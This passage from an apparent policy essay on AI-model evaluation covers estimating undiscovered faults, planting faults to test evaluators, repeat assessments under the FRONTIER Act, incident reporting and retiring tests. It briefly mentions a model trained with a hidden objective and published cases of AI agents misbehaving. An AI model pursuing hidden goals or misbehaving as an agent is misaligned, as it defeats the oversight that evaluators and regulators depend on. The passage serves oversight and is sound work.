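With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. If the teams had found three problems in common instead of four, the estimated total would be 40, and with five it would be 24. A standard correction for small samples gives about 28, with an approximate 95% range reaching about 41. The total can't be below the 18 already found.

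The method also assumes that the teams work independently, that Tarn doesn't change the model between the two searches, and that the problems reported are real. Someone has to judge correctly whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem. Each team must also be just as likely to find a problem the other team found as one it missed, which is unlikely if some problems are much easier to spot than others.

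Suppose Tarn-4 has 50 problems, 10 obvious and 40 subtle. Each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, or 10 problems in all. On average, they will have about 6.5 in common, so the formula gives a total of only about 15. The teams overlap so much because both find most of the obvious problems, and this makes the search look more complete than it was.

Shared blind spots have a similar effect. If neither team tests the model in Arabic, any number of problems in Arabic could exist without changing the estimate. Both teams could also miss the same flaws if they use the same AI model to search for them. If the teams divide the work, they will find few of the same problems and the estimate will be too high. But when both teams search the whole model, an underestimate is more likely, so the regulator should read the result as "probably at least 12 more". The estimate also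 doesn't measure severity, and one of the 12 could be worse than the 18 the teams found.

### Checking the evaluators

Planting problems is a more direct way to find out whether evaluators notice them. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US agents had carried fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary records wouldn't have shown these failures, because screeners can't record what they miss.

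Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A regulator could likewise give a licensed evaluator an altered model without saying it was a check. If the evaluator found six of ten planted faults along with 12 real ones, it probably found about 60% of the real ones too, which implies about 20 real faults in total. This estimate works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

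Planted faults take skill and money to make. Someone has to train and guard each altered model, which might be dangerous if it leaked. Evaluators may also learn to recognise the regulator's style and look for artificial faults while neglecting natural ones. The regulator would need to vary the faults, plant only a few, and make sure that no altered model reached customers.

Back-checks use real cases instead. In Gujarat, measuring a random sample a second time helped to make pollution auditors more honest, and when the Comptroller re-examined New York's 32 audits, the results showed that the city's own reviews were weak. The second evaluator should finish its work before it sees the first one's report, because otherwise it may just confirm the first one's findings. Each back-check costs about as much as the original test and takes up scarce experts' time. It also gives another group access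 to the developer's secrets.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government order this kind of check. Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary could require an ad hoc assessment of a very large developer at any time to reproduce earlier findings, see whether the developer made the recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident. A developer that refused could face the bill's daily fines. The Under Secretary could also revoke licences, which would give evaluators a reason to worry if nobody can reproduce their results.

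But section 5(h) doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any checks, and a busy or politically cautious official might never do so. It also doesn't require a different evaluator to carry them out, so a laboratory could end up checking its own findings. Congress could fix both problems by requiring a different evaluator to repeat a random sample of assessments every year. The Under Secretary could still order extra ones. Developers would object to the disruption, with some justification if a repeat came days before a release. Random checks could therefore take place after release unless there were signs of danger.

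### Learning from incidents

Incidents provide separate evidence of whether tests cover the right dangers. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). For each case, a regulator could ask whether earlier tests had detected that kind of behaviour, had been meant to detect it but failed, or had not covered it.

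Each answer would call for a different fix. Suppose tests had flagged three of the 19 incidents, missed six and not covered the other ten. OpenAI would have to explain why it hadn't prevented the three that were flagged. Evaluators would need to improve the tests that missed six, and someone would have to design new tests for the other ten. A regulator that knew only that there had been 19 incidents couldn't tell which fix mattered most.

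Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI chose to publish its cases, and a rival that published none might have had more. Ranking companies by published incidents would put the most open company at a disadvantage. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about the serious ones.

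Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. They would have to give the date, explain why the incident is critical and say whether it involved internal use. They wouldn't have to mention earlier tests, but the Under Secretary could require additional information by regulation. Asking which tests had covered the behaviour and what they found would make it much easier to compare incidents with earlier test results. Outsiders couldn't do this well themselves, because the Under Secretary's yearly incident report to Congress and the President would combine cases and leave out names, and the assessment reports the government holds would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

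Some failures of testing never cause an incident, and the people most likely to know about them work for the developer or the evaluator. A Tarn engineer may know that the company trained Tarn-4 on questions that closely resemble the official test. A junior scientist at the laboratory may know that a manager removed a bad result. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That is a sensible start, but the engineer who sees the training data might work in another department and so not be protected.

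The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. But the bill's definition of an incident doesn't cover a worthless test, so the channel should also accept reports about testing. Some of those reports will be mistaken or come from employees with a grudge, and investigating them takes time. Staff may also reveal trade secrets, though a law can limit that by protecting disclosures to the regulator more strongly than disclosures to the press.

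### Retiring old tests

Changing the questions regularly helps keep developers from training for them, but a whole type of test can also become useless. The student comparison might become much less informative if future criminals rely on agents that order supplies and run equipment for them. Tests, like findings, can have an expiry date. A rule might retire every test after two years unless the regulator publishes evidence that it still works.

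A long run of passes isn't enough reason to drop a test, because the test may still be able to detect faults. The regulator can check by running it on a model with a known fault. If the test finds the fault, it is worth keeping, at least as a quick check. If it doesn't, the regulator should replace it, whatever its past record.

Retiring a test makes it harder to follow progress over time, because scores on the new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Running both tests on the same few models for one round would show how the scores relate, though it would duplicate some work. Developers would also have to prepare for tests they hadn't seen before, which is inconvenient but partly intended.

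### When more checks create more paperwork

All of these remedies could make the problem worse, because each can add a form, a deadline and a person whose job is to check that the form is complete. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, a later paper by Power, tries to explain why auditing keeps expanding despite widespread criticism. Its explanation centres on the audit trail, because keeping one shapes the habits of the people who keep it. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave warned that complexity and compliance give false comfort, since long rules can lead people to focus on the process instead of the problem.

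The time spent on reports is easy to underestimate. If Tarn has 20 safety specialists and each spends one day a week on reports, it loses the equivalent of four full-time specialists. A new reporting duty that takes each of them another half-day a week would use up the equivalent of two more, and the specialists might have found a flaw in that time.

This is a good objection to checks that mainly produce documents about other documents. It is weaker against planted faults and repeat tests, which require someone to examine a model again and can be reported on one page. Regulators could also remove an old reporting duty of similar size whenever they add a new one.

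The warning signs could become targets too. If a regulator rewards evaluators for the share of their tests that change a release, evaluators will demand trivial changes. It is safer to use the figures only to decide where to look more closely, and never to pay or rank evaluators.

A regulator can often make time for the closer look by reading less. Suppose it receives 40 reports a year and its staff spend two working days on each, or 80 days in total. It could instead use software to check that the reports are complete, and spend the 80 days supervising repeat tests of four models, at 20 days each. The other 36 reports would get little human attention unless one of the signs looked bad, so the staff would miss some mistakes that careful reading would have caught. But no developer or evaluator would know in advance which four models the regulator would pick.
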